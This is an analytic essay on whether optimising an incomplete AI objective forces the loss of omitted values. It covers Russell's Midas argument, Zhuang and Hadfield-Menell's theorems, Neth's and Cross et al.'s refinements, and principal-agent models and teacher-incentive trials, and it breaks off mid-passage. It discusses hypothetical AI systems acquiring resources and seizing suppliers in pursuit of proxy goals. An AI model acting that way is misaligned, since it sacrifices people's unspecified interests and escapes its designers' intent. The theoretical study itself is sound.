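# Does Optimising Some Values Force the Loss of Others? Shared Resources and the Argument from Omitted Values

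## The claim that omitted values lose out, and the questions that test it

The argument from omitted values is one of the standard reasons for thinking that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous. It holds that a powerful system working from an incomplete list of what people value will sacrifice whatever the list leaves out, even if nobody builds malice into it. The designers pick something they can score, the system becomes very good at raising the score, and the values they left out are lost. The same reasoning applies to a school that teaches to the test or a firm that chases one sales figure.

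An optimiser, in the sense that matters for this argument, is any system that searches for states of the world that score higher on an objective. An AI system, a firm and a ranking algorithm all qualify. The values that appear in the objective are specified values; those that people hold but the objective leaves out are omitted values. An objective that stands in for everything people value without covering all of it is a proxy objective. With these terms the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

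1. The optimiser's objective contains only some of what people value.
2. A strong optimiser raises the specified values as far as it can.
3. The specified and omitted values draw on the same finite resources.
4. Therefore the optimiser drives the omitted values down.

Few people dispute the first premise. The philosopher Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that we measure test scores when we care about education, and count steps when we care about health, because measuring everything we care about is too hard. The second premise describes how strong the optimiser is. The third, the resource premise, connects the two kinds of value, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

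### Russell's statement of the intuition

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2014 that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables that describe the world "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, he wrote, they may find the result very bad. He compared this to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Russell was replying to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), an essay on the website Edge that treats fear of an AI takeover as a kind of religion. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford reprinted the passage.

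That sentence doesn't explain why the remaining variables should move at all, or why they should move down. In the Midas story, they move down because his gold and his dinner compete for the same matter, since a loaf can't be both bread and metal. Russell also gave a reason just before the sentence, when he wrote that any sufficiently capable system will seek physical and computational resources because they help with its task. Russell (2017) repeated the point in conference slides. So his argument includes a resource premise, but people who quote only the one sentence tend to omit it.

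### Scarcity in a hospital department

A hospital department has 1,000 staff hours a week, and each operation takes ten. The staff also spend time at the bedside explaining, listening and calming people down, which patients value too. Suppose the managers let a program set the rota, and its only objective is to maximise the number of operations. Operations are then the specified value and bedside time is the omitted one.

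The feasible set contains every combination of operations and bedside hours that the department can reach with its current staff and methods. Lecture notes from Stanford University likewise define the feasible region of an optimisation problem as all the choices that satisfy every constraint. A hundred operations with no bedside time is feasible, and so is fifty operations with 500 bedside hours, but sixty operations with 500 hours is not. The opportunity cost of a thing is what people must give up to get it, so when every hour is in use, the opportunity cost of an operation is ten bedside hours.

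The Pareto frontier is the outer edge of the feasible set, where no value can rise unless another falls. Most real departments sit inside it. Say this one does 60 operations and 200 hours of bedside care, which takes 800 staff hours, and spends the other 200 filling in the same forms twice. The distance between this state and the frontier is slack. If the program abolishes the duplicate forms, it can add 20 operations without reducing bedside care. After that the slack is gone and staff time is a binding constraint, meaning a limit that the department has reached. Each further operation takes ten hours from bedside care, and at 100 operations no bedside care is left.

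If the operating theatres have room for only 90 operations a week, the program stops at 90, which uses 900 hours. Bedside time must then fall from 200 hours to at most 100, but nothing in the objective pushes it any lower. Whether the spare 100 hours go to patients or to staff breaks depends on something other than the program's goal.

### What the mathematics of corners shows

Defenders of Russell's sentence sometimes support it with mathematics. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a book on AI risk, quotes the sentence and adds that the fundamental theorem of linear programming makes it certain in one class of problems. Linear programming maximises a weighted sum subject to limits that are themselves weighted sums. Under the theorem, if such a problem has a best solution, it has one at a corner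 of the feasible region.

A small problem from lecture slides by Brown University (2024) is enough to check how far this goes. The task is to maximise 3x + 2y, where neither x nor y can fall below zero, within these limits:

- 4x + 2y ≤ 16
- x + 2y ≤ 8
- x + y ≤ 5

The best point is x = 3, y = 2, with a score of 13. If people value 3x + 2y but the optimiser maximises only x, it moves to x = 4, y = 0. The omitted quantity, y, falls to its minimum, as the argument implies, and the score people care about falls to 12.

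y fell because of the limit 4x + 2y ≤ 16, in which every unit of y takes up room that x could have. If y did not draw on that limit, it would become 4x ≤ 16. The highest x would still be 4, but y could be anywhere from 0 to 1 without affecting it. Two corners would tie for best, and the theorem does not imply that the one where y is zero would be chosen. If the original limit held but every two units of x needed at least one unit of y, an optimiser that maximises only x would settle at x = 3.2 and y = 1.6, raising y from zero because x requires it. All of these answers lie at corners, but the corner has to be bad for y only when the two quantities compete.

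### Three claims that people run together

Much of the disagreement about this argument comes from treating three claims as one: that tradeoffs exist at the frontier, that an optimiser will reach it, and that the loss there is catastrophic.

Tradeoffs exist at the frontier almost by definition. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes the frontier as the set of states from which no attribute can increase unless another decreases or the world leaves the feasible set. The exception is when one state is best on every count. If a hospital's operating theatres can hold at most 90 operations and its patients want at most 100 hours of company, 1,000 staff hours cover both in full. The frontier is then a single point, with no tradeoff. When there are many values, the definition guarantees only that *some* other value falls when one rises, not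 which one. Extra operations may reduce the company patients get without affecting the hospital's art collection.

Whether an optimiser reaches the frontier depends on its power and the time it has, and the formal work mostly assumes it has enough of both. The theorems in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), the best-known formal version of the argument, require that the machine eventually bring its proxy score to the highest feasible value or raise it without limit. Cross and colleagues study what happens as optimising power grows to infinity. Neth acknowledges that such results concern the long run and don't show how quickly anything happens. An optimiser with an incomplete objective may also finish its work and still be inside the frontier. In the altered version of the Brown problem, it can stop at x = 4, y = 0, although y could rise without reducing x,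 because its objective gives it no reason to raise y. People can therefore lose an omitted value through neglect as well as through competition, and neglect is much easier to remedy.

The claim of catastrophe needs the most extra support. Driving a value to its lower bound does harm only to the extent that the lower bound is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the state in which all omitted attributes are at their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". Neth illustrates this with a world of two values, happiness x and beauty y, in which neither can fall below zero, the feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and total value is x + y. An optimiser that maximises happiness alone ends at about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world began with 3 of each, total value has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, total value has risen from 4 to 4.25, although beauty has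 vanished. Both outcomes fall short of the best feasible state, which has about 3.32 of each. For the argument to end in harm, some omitted value must matter so much that no gain in other values makes up for its loss. Facts about resources cannot establish this, because it is a claim about what people value.

An objective can lead to a bad result even if it omits no values. Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed ingredients budget and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. They prove that every state on the frontier is singled out by some objective that increases with both values, including the state where the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction disappears. How bad things can get therefore depends on the worst point on the frontier, and so on the shape of the feasible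 set. Some shapes allow an objective that reduces human value to its minimum, and others allow no serious loss; Cross and colleagues regard both kinds as unnatural. They also stress that they have shown only that ruinous objectives exist, and their model does not give the odds that training would produce one.

### Who doubts the resource premise and who defends it

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build the premise into their model, where raising any attribute always uses up some of a limited capacity. Critics object that this fits poorly with improvements that save more resources than they use, such as a design that needs less material or a negotiation that spares two countries a war. The usual reply is that every change uses some energy. That is true, but a better design can save more energy than it uses, so the reply does not settle whether two particular values compete.

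Another doubt concerns optimisers with limited goals. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* calls Russell's sentence "not immediately obvious", since a system that has to make 15 widgets can do so in an efficient factory and leave the rest of the world alone. But it adds that in an uncertain world the same system scores better by making more certain that it has 15, which may lead it to build spare capacity and take over its suppliers. *If Anyone Builds It* defends the premise by arguing that a superintelligent system would have options no person has ever had, so even its ordinary choices would be extreme by human standards.

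### Four questions

These disputes are hard to settle for values in general, but much easier for a particular pair of values and a particular optimiser. Four questions distinguish most cases.

1. *Do the two values use the same inputs?* Operations and bedside care both need staff hours. The art collection does not. Where two values share no input that is scarce, the resource premise fails for that pair, though a shared input can be hard to spot: the collection and the theatres may both depend on the same annual budget.

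2. *Is there slack?* In the hospital, 200 hours of duplicate paperwork were enough for 20 more operations at no cost to patients. Slack delays the conflict, and its size determines for how long. An observer who sees both values rising may be watching the department use up its slack.

3. *Does growth leave more for both?* Suppose the department expands from 1,000 staff hours to 1,500 and bedside care goes from 200 hours to 240. Its share has dropped from 20 to 16 per cent while the amount has increased, and patients are better off. This holds only if some of the new hours reach the bedside, and a program that counts operations has no reason to send them there.

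4. *Does the optimiser's demand for resources stop?* A program that has to fill 90 theatre slots, and can do nothing about their number, leaves 100 staff hours over. If it can also get new theatres built, it will carry on to 100 operations, take the last bedside hour, and then start looking for more staff.

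## What the proofs assume about resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned the argument from omitted values into a theorem by including scarcity in their definition of what is possible. Applying the theorem to a real case requires knowing what the resource premise means mathematically and which steps depend on it.

### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people care about. The model adds four things:

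- A utility function U(s), which measures how good a state is for people. It is continuous, and it rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay put.
- A constraint function C(s). A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
- A lower bound bᵢ for each attribute.
- A proxy objective. The designers pick J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L, and give the optimiser (a "robot" in the paper) a score that depends on those J attributes alone and rises with each of them.

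The robot starts at some state, moves continuously through feasible states, and either ends at the highest feasible score or raises its score without limit. The model puts no other restriction on its route.

The resource premise lies in C, although the model has no resources in the ordinary sense, such as staff hours, steel or money. C only determines which combinations of attributes are possible. An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, asked Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to clarify what they meant by "resources". But because C rises with every attribute, the attributes behave as if they all drew on one shared resource. Increasing any of them brings the world closer to the limit, and decreasing any of them moves it further away.

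An earlier supplement to the paper, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), describes the idea more modestly, as a physical constraint that "may prevent" all attributes from rising together indefinitely. Few would dispute that. The formal assumption is much stronger, since it makes every attribute compete with every other at every level.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

Theorem 1 covers the case where the robot's path settles at some state s*. In that state, every omitted attribute sits at its lower bound. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

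1. Suppose the path settles at s*, and some omitted attribute k is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower k by a small amount. C is strictly increasing in k, so C drops below zero and there is now room to spare.
3. Spend that room on a specified attribute j. C is continuous, so j can rise a little without pushing C above zero.
4. The robot's score ignores k, so step 2 cost it nothing. The score rises with j, so step 3 improved it. The new state is feasible and scores higher than s*.
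5. But the robot ends at the highest feasible score, so it cannot have settled at s*.

Steps 2 and 3 use the shared resource. Step 2 requires that cutting k frees something, and step 3 requires that what is freed is useful for j. A single C that rises with every attribute guarantees both. If k and j had separate budgets, step 2 would still hold but step 3 would fail.

Step 3 would also fail if j depended on k. In the altered Brown problem from the previous section, every two units of x needed at least one unit of y, so cutting y tightened the limit on x. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude such cases by assuming that any state feasible under their C stays feasible when one attribute falls, as long as that attribute stays above its lower bound. Economists call this free disposal. For a hospital, it means that managers can always cut bedside care without reducing the number of operations, which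 is false if the cuts frighten patients into cancelling.

A different reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wrote that the strict-increase assumptions "are doing a lot of work". In the reviewer's prose restatement of Theorem 1, an optimal agent goes as far as possible in one direction if moving that way always increases what it can gain in the others. The reviewer worried that a quick reader would think the theorem proves more than it does. That worry seems fair, because the premise already contains most of the conclusion, which is why the proof takes only a few lines.

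The theorem also applies when the proxy is only correlated with what people value, because, as Neth points out, the proof never uses the assumption that U rises with every attribute, only that the proxy rises with the attributes it includes. Suppose people care only about x, and the designers optimise y because x and y have tended to go together. If both draw on C, then x is an omitted attribute, and the optimiser pushes it to its minimum. This is one explanation of why a reliable correlation between x and y can vanish once somebody optimises y, and it also needs the resource premise.

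### The content-ranking example

The paper's worked example is a system that ranks posts for a website's users. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality (whether interactions are meaningful), content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include revenue and engagement quality in the proxy and omit diversity and well-being.

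In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plot of the result, utility rises, levels off and then falls. They describe a starting state high in diversity and well-being but give no numbers for it, and they state no lower bounds. The figures below are therefore calculated from their two formulas, assuming lower bounds of zero, a proxy that adds up the two specified attributes, and starting values of 1 for each specified attribute and 7 for each omitted one.

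| Each specified attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy score | True utility | Omitted units lost per specified unit gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 7 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | – |

The squares of the starting values add up to exactly 100, the limit, so every gain in revenue or engagement quality reduces diversity or well-being from the first step. The exchange is most favourable at the start, when every value is 5. There, one unit gained takes away exactly one unit, and utility is at its maximum. The robot keeps going even as each further unit takes away more diversity or well-being, because its score counts only revenue and engagement quality.

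Utility drops below its starting level only when the proxy score passes 14, out of a possible 14.14. A robot that stopped at 98 per cent of the highest score would leave utility at about 16.7, slightly better than the start. So the net harm in this example comes from pursuing roughly the last one per cent of the score. That figure depends on the illustrative sum-of-squares constraint, and a different constraint would put the turning point elsewhere.

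### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 1 shows that the omitted attributes end up at their minimum, but that minimum may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large.

The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded, when the attributes' lower bounds are ignored. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u. By Theorem 2, this condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute k, there is a threshold such that optimising the proxy ends with utility at u or lower whenever the lower bound of k is below that threshold.

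The main half of the proof reuses the exchange from Theorem 1. For any level u, compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among the feasible states with utility of at least u. Cutting k a little and raising j a little from there increases the proxy score. Since no feasible state with utility of at least u scores higher than the original, the new state must have utility below u. A robot that approaches the highest possible score therefore has to leave the region where utility is at least u. The only extra requirement is that k can still fall at that point, which is why there is a clause about its lower bound.

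In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and total value is x + y, beauty cannot fall below 0. Without that floor, an optimiser of happiness alone could cut beauty to −10, which would raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32 but lower total value to −5.68. It would make this cut because its objective includes the gain of 0.07 in happiness but not the loss of 10 in beauty. Further cuts to beauty would always raise happiness, by smaller and smaller amounts.

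This needs a stronger resource premise than Theorem 1 does. Cutting an omitted value must free resources for the specified values, however low the omitted value already is. The hospital doesn't meet this condition, because its rota program can cut bedside hours only until none remain. Patients could be more miserable than neglect leaves them, but making them so would use staff time instead of saving it.

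The ranking example doesn't work like that either. The squares grow again below zero, so a diversity of −3 would use as much of the budget as a diversity of 3. A robot free to push diversity and well-being below zero would still stop at zero, with utility at 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Theorem 2 to explain the example. The example does show utility peaking and then declining, but it doesn't show unlimited loss.

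Proposition 1 in the same paper lists three conditions that together guarantee compactness. They use sensitivity, which is how much utility rises per unit of C used up, or (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ).

1. *The sensitivity of each attribute never increases as the attribute grows, and it tends to zero.* This is diminishing returns: the more there is of something, the less it is worth to spend further capacity on it.
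2. *U and C are additively separable.* Each is a sum of terms, and each term depends on one attribute only.
3. *∂C/∂sᵢ is at least η, for some fixed η above zero.* Every unit of every attribute always takes up at least a certain amount of capacity.

The first condition is plausible for most things people want. The second rules out interaction between attributes, so a varied feed could not reduce the resources needed to produce good conversations. The reviewer who complained about the strict-increase assumptions called separability "an incredibly strong assumption" and wanted it written out in the formulas. The third makes scarcity unconditional, because each unit cut from an omitted attribute frees at least η, however low the attribute already is. A problem can fail these conditions and still be compact. The happiness and beauty example fails the third, since the capacity that beauty takes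 up approaches zero as beauty falls.

### Is there room for efficiency gains?

The model has some room for better designs and negotiated deals, so the critics in the previous section overstate their case when they say it has none. C limits which states can exist but doesn't penalise moving between them. If the world starts with C below zero, every attribute can rise at once until C reaches zero. Abolishing the hospital's duplicate forms is an example, and a deal that benefits both sides can be another.

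The ranking formulas can show what happens from such a start. If each specified attribute starts at 1 and each omitted one at 3, the squares add up to 20, against a limit of 100, and utility is 8. All four attributes could rise to 5, for a utility of 20.

Whether the omitted attributes rise depends on the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an "efficient" robot as one that never moves an attribute further from its starting value than its score requires. From this start, it can raise revenue and engagement quality to 6.4 each and leave diversity and well-being at 3, which brings utility to 18.8 and uses up the budget. The robot then takes from diversity and well-being until both are zero and utility is 14.1. Because of the slack, people still end up better off than at the start, when utility was 8, but diversity and well-being never rise above 3. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this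 holds in general. If an efficient robot had raised an omitted attribute, undoing the rise would leave its score unchanged and free some capacity, so it never makes such a rise.

A robot that is not efficient can do much worse, since it might cut well-being enormously for a tiny gain in revenue. By Proposition 3, if people have to plan for the worst possible route, the best they can do is switch the robot off immediately and gain nothing.

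So the critics are wrong that the model has no room for shared gains, but in the model those gains go to the specified attributes, and the limit C cannot change. Suppose the ranking system finds a format that halves the attention a good conversation takes. We could say that C included this format from the beginning, so the website was always far inside the frontier. This saves the theorems, but the frontier then has to reflect every technique that anyone could ever discover, and the "long run" in which omitted values vanish may be very long. Alternatively, we could say that C has changed, but then the theorems applied to a budget that no longer exists, and they don't settle how much the growth leaves for the omitted values.

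The remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose assume the same fixed budget. One is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy is the true utility function with the omitted attributes frozen at their starting values, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the ranking example with the frontier start, however, such a robot can gain nothing, because no capacity is free and the specified pair already has the best split of its small share. From the start with slack, it climbs to 18.8 and stops. Under this remedy, the robot can gain only by using the slack and by shifting capacity among the specified attributes.

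A third reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell objected that holding things constant is often undesirable. If a tree is growing and the proxy omits its height, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back to the same height. The remedy therefore only suits a world in which the robot is the sole source of change.

The other remedy is to change the proxy as the world changes. At each step, the designers put the most and the least sensitive attributes into the proxy and freeze the rest. Proposition 5 shows that this converges to the best feasible state, which in the ranking example is 5 of everything. The third reviewer and Neth reply that you can only rank attributes by sensitivity if you know the true utility function, and in that case you could give it to the robot.

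### Whether the minimum is bad

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for deriving harm from it. Compactness is in one respect too weak, because it holds both when each value starts at 3, where optimising happiness alone does damage, and when each starts at 2, where doing so helps. The outcomes differ because of the starting point, which compactness ignores, and the floor under beauty, which keeps the second case from turning bad.

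In another respect the compactness assumption is too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound. If u is below that bound, every state has utility of at least u, so the set is the whole region where C(s) ≤ 0, which extends downward without limit. Neth's illustration replaces x + y with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, although the ranking of states is unchanged, the best feasible state is still about 3.32 of each value, and the optimiser still heads for the same corner.

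He offers two conditions in its place:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimising the proxy never ends in the best feasible state.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if nobody had done anything.

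Minimal Balance can fail even where compactness holds. In one of his examples, the constraint is 2^(x+3) + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither value can fall below zero, and total value is x + 2y. The objective omits x, but this does no harm because x uses so much of the resource relative to its worth that the best feasible state has none of it. Even where Minimal Balance holds, doing nothing may be worse than optimising the incomplete objective, as in the case that starts at 2 of each. He therefore needs Actual Balance to show harm relative to the present. Actual Balance in effect claims that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and he compares it to Chesterton's fence, the advice not to tear down an arrangement before you understand why it is there.

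Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary, as the ranking example with a starting utility of 16 shows. Setting diversity to zero and sharing the budget equally among the other three attributes raises utility to 17.3. Setting well-being to zero instead has the same effect, so Actual Balance fails. Optimising the proxy still lowers utility to 14.1, because by Theorem 1 it drives both omitted attributes to zero. People can lose either one and still be better off than at the start, but not both.

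He also defines two measures of loss. Ideal loss is the gap between the best feasible utility and the utility where the optimiser ends. Actual loss is the gap between the starting utility and that same end point. The first tells you how much it would be worth paying to find and optimise the true objective. Worked out for the examples so far, they look like this:

| Case | Start | Best feasible | End | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
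|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, start on the frontier | 16 | 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Ranking, start with slack | 8 | 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 | −6.1 |
| Happiness and beauty, 3 of each | 6 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 2.4 | 1.75 |
| Happiness and beauty, 2 of each | 4 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 2.4 | −0.25 |

Minimal Balance and Actual Balance do not change the resource premise. Neth argues that optimising the proxy is bad because it minimises every omitted attribute, and minimising them all is bad. The two conditions support the second of these premises. The first still depends on Theorem 1, which assumes a cost function that rises in every attribute. If an omitted value doesn't use the same resources as the specified ones, the argument doesn't show that people will lose it, however much they care about it.

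A fourth reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rejected the whole set-up, partly because AI systems at the time did narrow tasks, and partly because broad human preferences may not reduce to a single number. The first objection is weaker now that general-purpose systems are common. The conditions answer the second, because Actual Balance needs an ordering of states from worse to better rather than a single number, and that ordering can leave some pairs of states unranked.

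### Objectives that leave nothing out

All of this concerns objectives that omit something, but the restaurant agent in the previous section left nothing out and could still end badly. Cross and colleagues work out when an objective that rises with every attribute can lead to a bad outcome. They call an objective η-catastrophic if, as optimising power grows without limit, expected human value ends at η or below, whatever the starting point or method of optimisation. They prove (Theorem 6.1) that, in a bounded feasible set, an objective that rises with every attribute can be η-catastrophic if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier has a value of η or less.

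In the ranking example, the worst points on the frontier have 10 of one attribute and none of the others, for a utility of 10. An objective equal to ad revenue plus one thousandth of the sum of the cubes of the other three attributes rises with all four. Yet its highest feasible score is at 10 units of revenue and nothing else, because the first few units of diversity or well-being add almost nothing to it. This objective omits no value, but it leads to a lower utility than the proxy that ignored two attributes, which ended at 14.1. No objective that rises with all four attributes can end with a utility below 10, because its optimum is always on the frontier.

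Cross and colleagues show that an objective like this can drive human value to the lowest level in the whole feasible set only if the set contains a state that neither dominates nor is dominated by any other state. One state dominates another if it has at least as much of every attribute and more of at least one. Their example is a tilted rhombus, where people most prefer one corner and the objective picks the opposite one. Free disposal rules out this worst case. In the ranking model, the state with zero of everything is worse than all the others, so it alone has the lowest value, and no objective that rises with every attribute would pick it.

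Theorem 6.1 still depends on scarcity, because without tradeoffs the frontier would be a single point and every such objective would pick it. The other theorems in the same paper use no resource constraint. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People rate the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one that makes two trains collide, 0. The agent's objective agrees on the first three but gives the collision 1.0. A strong optimiser picks the collision because the objective is wrong about that state, although no value has lost resources to another. Cross and colleagues prove that, when there are finitely many states and people rate none of them as perfect, an objective this bad can get through training if the training tolerates disagreement about a single state. In a continuous world, any tolerance is enough, although they concede that the objective they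 construct for that proof is not natural. The catastrophe result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also assumes no shared budget. It depends on how much information the proxy carries about what people prefer.

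## Checking whether two values use the same inputs

Theorem 1 requires a single budget that every value draws on. You can often find out whether two real values share one by listing what each uses, such as staff time, money, floor space, materials, energy and the attention of the people who benefit. You can then check whether the optimiser could turn any input that only one value uses into something the other needs.

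At the hospital, operations need surgeons, nurses, theatre hours and sterile supplies. The art collection needs wall space, a curator and insurance, so the two lists of inputs have nothing in common.

It is easy to miss an input that an activity uses up as a side effect, as when building work at night uses up the quiet that patients need for sleep. It is also easy to miss that one value can be an input to the other, as bedside care is to operations if neglected patients cancel. An input on both lists doesn't matter if there is plenty of it.

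### Two budgets instead of one

Suppose ten units of one input support x, ten units of a different input support y, and each unit of input yields one unit of value. The feasible set is then x ≤ 10 and y ≤ 10. An optimiser that maximises x reaches x = 10 whatever the level of y. Cutting y by one unit frees a unit of y's input, but that input cannot produce x, so the exchange behind Theorem 1 cannot take place.

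If we pool the same twenty units into one budget, x + y ≤ 20, the optimiser ends at x = 20 and y = 0. The total is the same as before, and whether y is lost depends entirely on whether x can use y's share.

Two values can use the same inputs even when the constraint is additively separable in the sense of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 1. For example, the pooled limit x + y ≤ 20 is additively separable because each term contains only one value, but the two values still compete for every unit.

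Separate budgets remove the pressure on y, but they don't protect it. At x = 10, the states with y = 10 and y = 0 get the same score, so the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can ruin y on the way there. The fate of y then depends on habit, accident and other people. For example, a hospital's rota program gains nothing from selling the paintings or from mending the roof above them. This kind of loss is easy to prevent, because people can put someone else in charge of y's budget without taking anything from x.

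### Paying for one task out of two

Most real cases fall somewhere between one budget and two. The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this middle ground with an employer who hires someone to do two tasks but can measure only one of them. Its leading example is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. People were debating at the time whether to pay teachers by test scores.

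The worker puts effort t₁ into the measured task and t₂ into the unmeasured one. The function C(t₁, t₂) gives the personal cost of this effort. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured work. The worker raises each effort until a little more of it would cost as much as it earns:

- measured task: C₁ = α
- unmeasured task: C₂ = 0

Here C₁ and C₂ are the costs of a little more effort on each task. The important quantity is C₁₂, the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are cost substitutes, as when an hour of drilling leaves the teacher more tired for the discussion class. If it is negative, they are cost complements, perhaps because preparing one lesson also prepares half of the other.

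A simple cost function that fits these assumptions is

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + c·t₁·t₂ − m(t₁ + t₂)

where C₁₂ equals c. The last term is there because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a bonus and even enjoy it up to a point. In the example below, m is chosen so that a worker without a bonus spends four hours on each task. The employer then offers a bonus of 3 per hour of measured work. With c = 0.5 and m = 6, the two conditions are t₁ + 0.5t₂ = 9 and t₂ + 0.5t₁ = 6, which gives 8 hours and 2 hours.

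| Relation between the tasks | c | Hours before the bonus (measured, unmeasured) | Hours after the bonus | Hours after the bonus if m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost substitutes | 0.5 | 4, 4 | 8, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 4, 4 | 7, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Cost complements | −0.5 | 4, 4 | 8, 6 | 4, 2 |

The same bonus halves the unmeasured work in the first row, leaves it unchanged in the second and raises it by half in the third. The last column describes a worker who gets no satisfaction from either task and works only for the bonus, which is closer to the optimiser in the argument from omitted values. This worker does no unmeasured work unless the tasks are cost complements. When the tasks are independent, the worker neglects the unmeasured one because it takes effort and brings no reward.

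If we ignore the worker's dislike of risk, the best bonus in the model is α = B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂, where B₁ and B₂ are what an extra hour on each task is worth to the employer, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. In the example C₂₂ is 1. Suppose B₁ is 5 and B₂ is 10. The best bonus is then 10 if the tasks are cost complements, 5 if they are independent, and zero if they are cost substitutes. In the last case the employer does best with a fixed wage, even if the measurement is perfect.

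Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider the extreme case where the cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, so the worker can move hours freely between tasks. Any bonus on the measured task then leads the worker to spend every hour on it. Their example is a builder renovating a house, where punctuality is easy to check but care and courtesy are not. If the job is worthless without some care, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time. This case is the closest the model comes to Theorem 1, because there is a single budget of hours and the omitted value falls to its minimum.

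One of their remedies is to split the job. They find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, with strong incentives only for the first. The two sets of tasks then no longer compete for the same worker's attention. The hospital could do the same with a bedside team whose hours the rota program can't change.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the result to the design of objectives for AI systems. They suggest that it is sometimes better to leave an easily scored task out of the objective, or to reward it only weakly, because rewarding it strongly can worsen performance on tasks that nobody can score.

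### Three field tests

The model predicts that a reward can raise or lower the unrewarded outcome. Of three large reward schemes, two for teachers and one for doctors, one raised that outcome, one had no measurable effect on it and one lowered it slightly. For the school results, a gain of 0.1 standard deviations (SD) moves a pupil from the middle of the ranking to about the 54th percentile.

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a randomised trial in 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. In 100 schools, teachers could earn a bonus for their own pupils' average gains in maths and language. In another 100, the bonus depended on the gains of the whole school, and the remaining 100 served as a comparison. Bonuses averaged around 3 per cent of a year's pay. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 SD in maths and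 0.17 SD in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 SD in science and 0.18 SD in social studies, which earned no bonus.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman then looked for the source of these extra gains. Once they accounted for each pupil's progress in maths and language, attending a bonus school made almost no further difference to science or social studies. The schools had apparently taught the unrewarded subjects much as before, and pupils did better in them because they had improved in the rewarded ones. Language mattered more than maths for social studies, as one would expect if better readers learn more from any textbook. In science in the second year, however, the remaining difference was −0.05 SD, significant only at the 10 per cent level. Teachers may have put slightly less effort into science, but if they did, the gains from maths and language more than made up for it.

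The Kenyan trial had a similar design but a different result. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied 100 struggling primary schools in western Kenya, 50 of them chosen at random for a prize scheme that ran through 1998 and 1999. Teachers in the winning schools received goods such as a suit or a tea set, worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary. The prizes depended on the district exam scores of all pupils in grades 4 to 8, and pupils who missed an exam were given a very low score.

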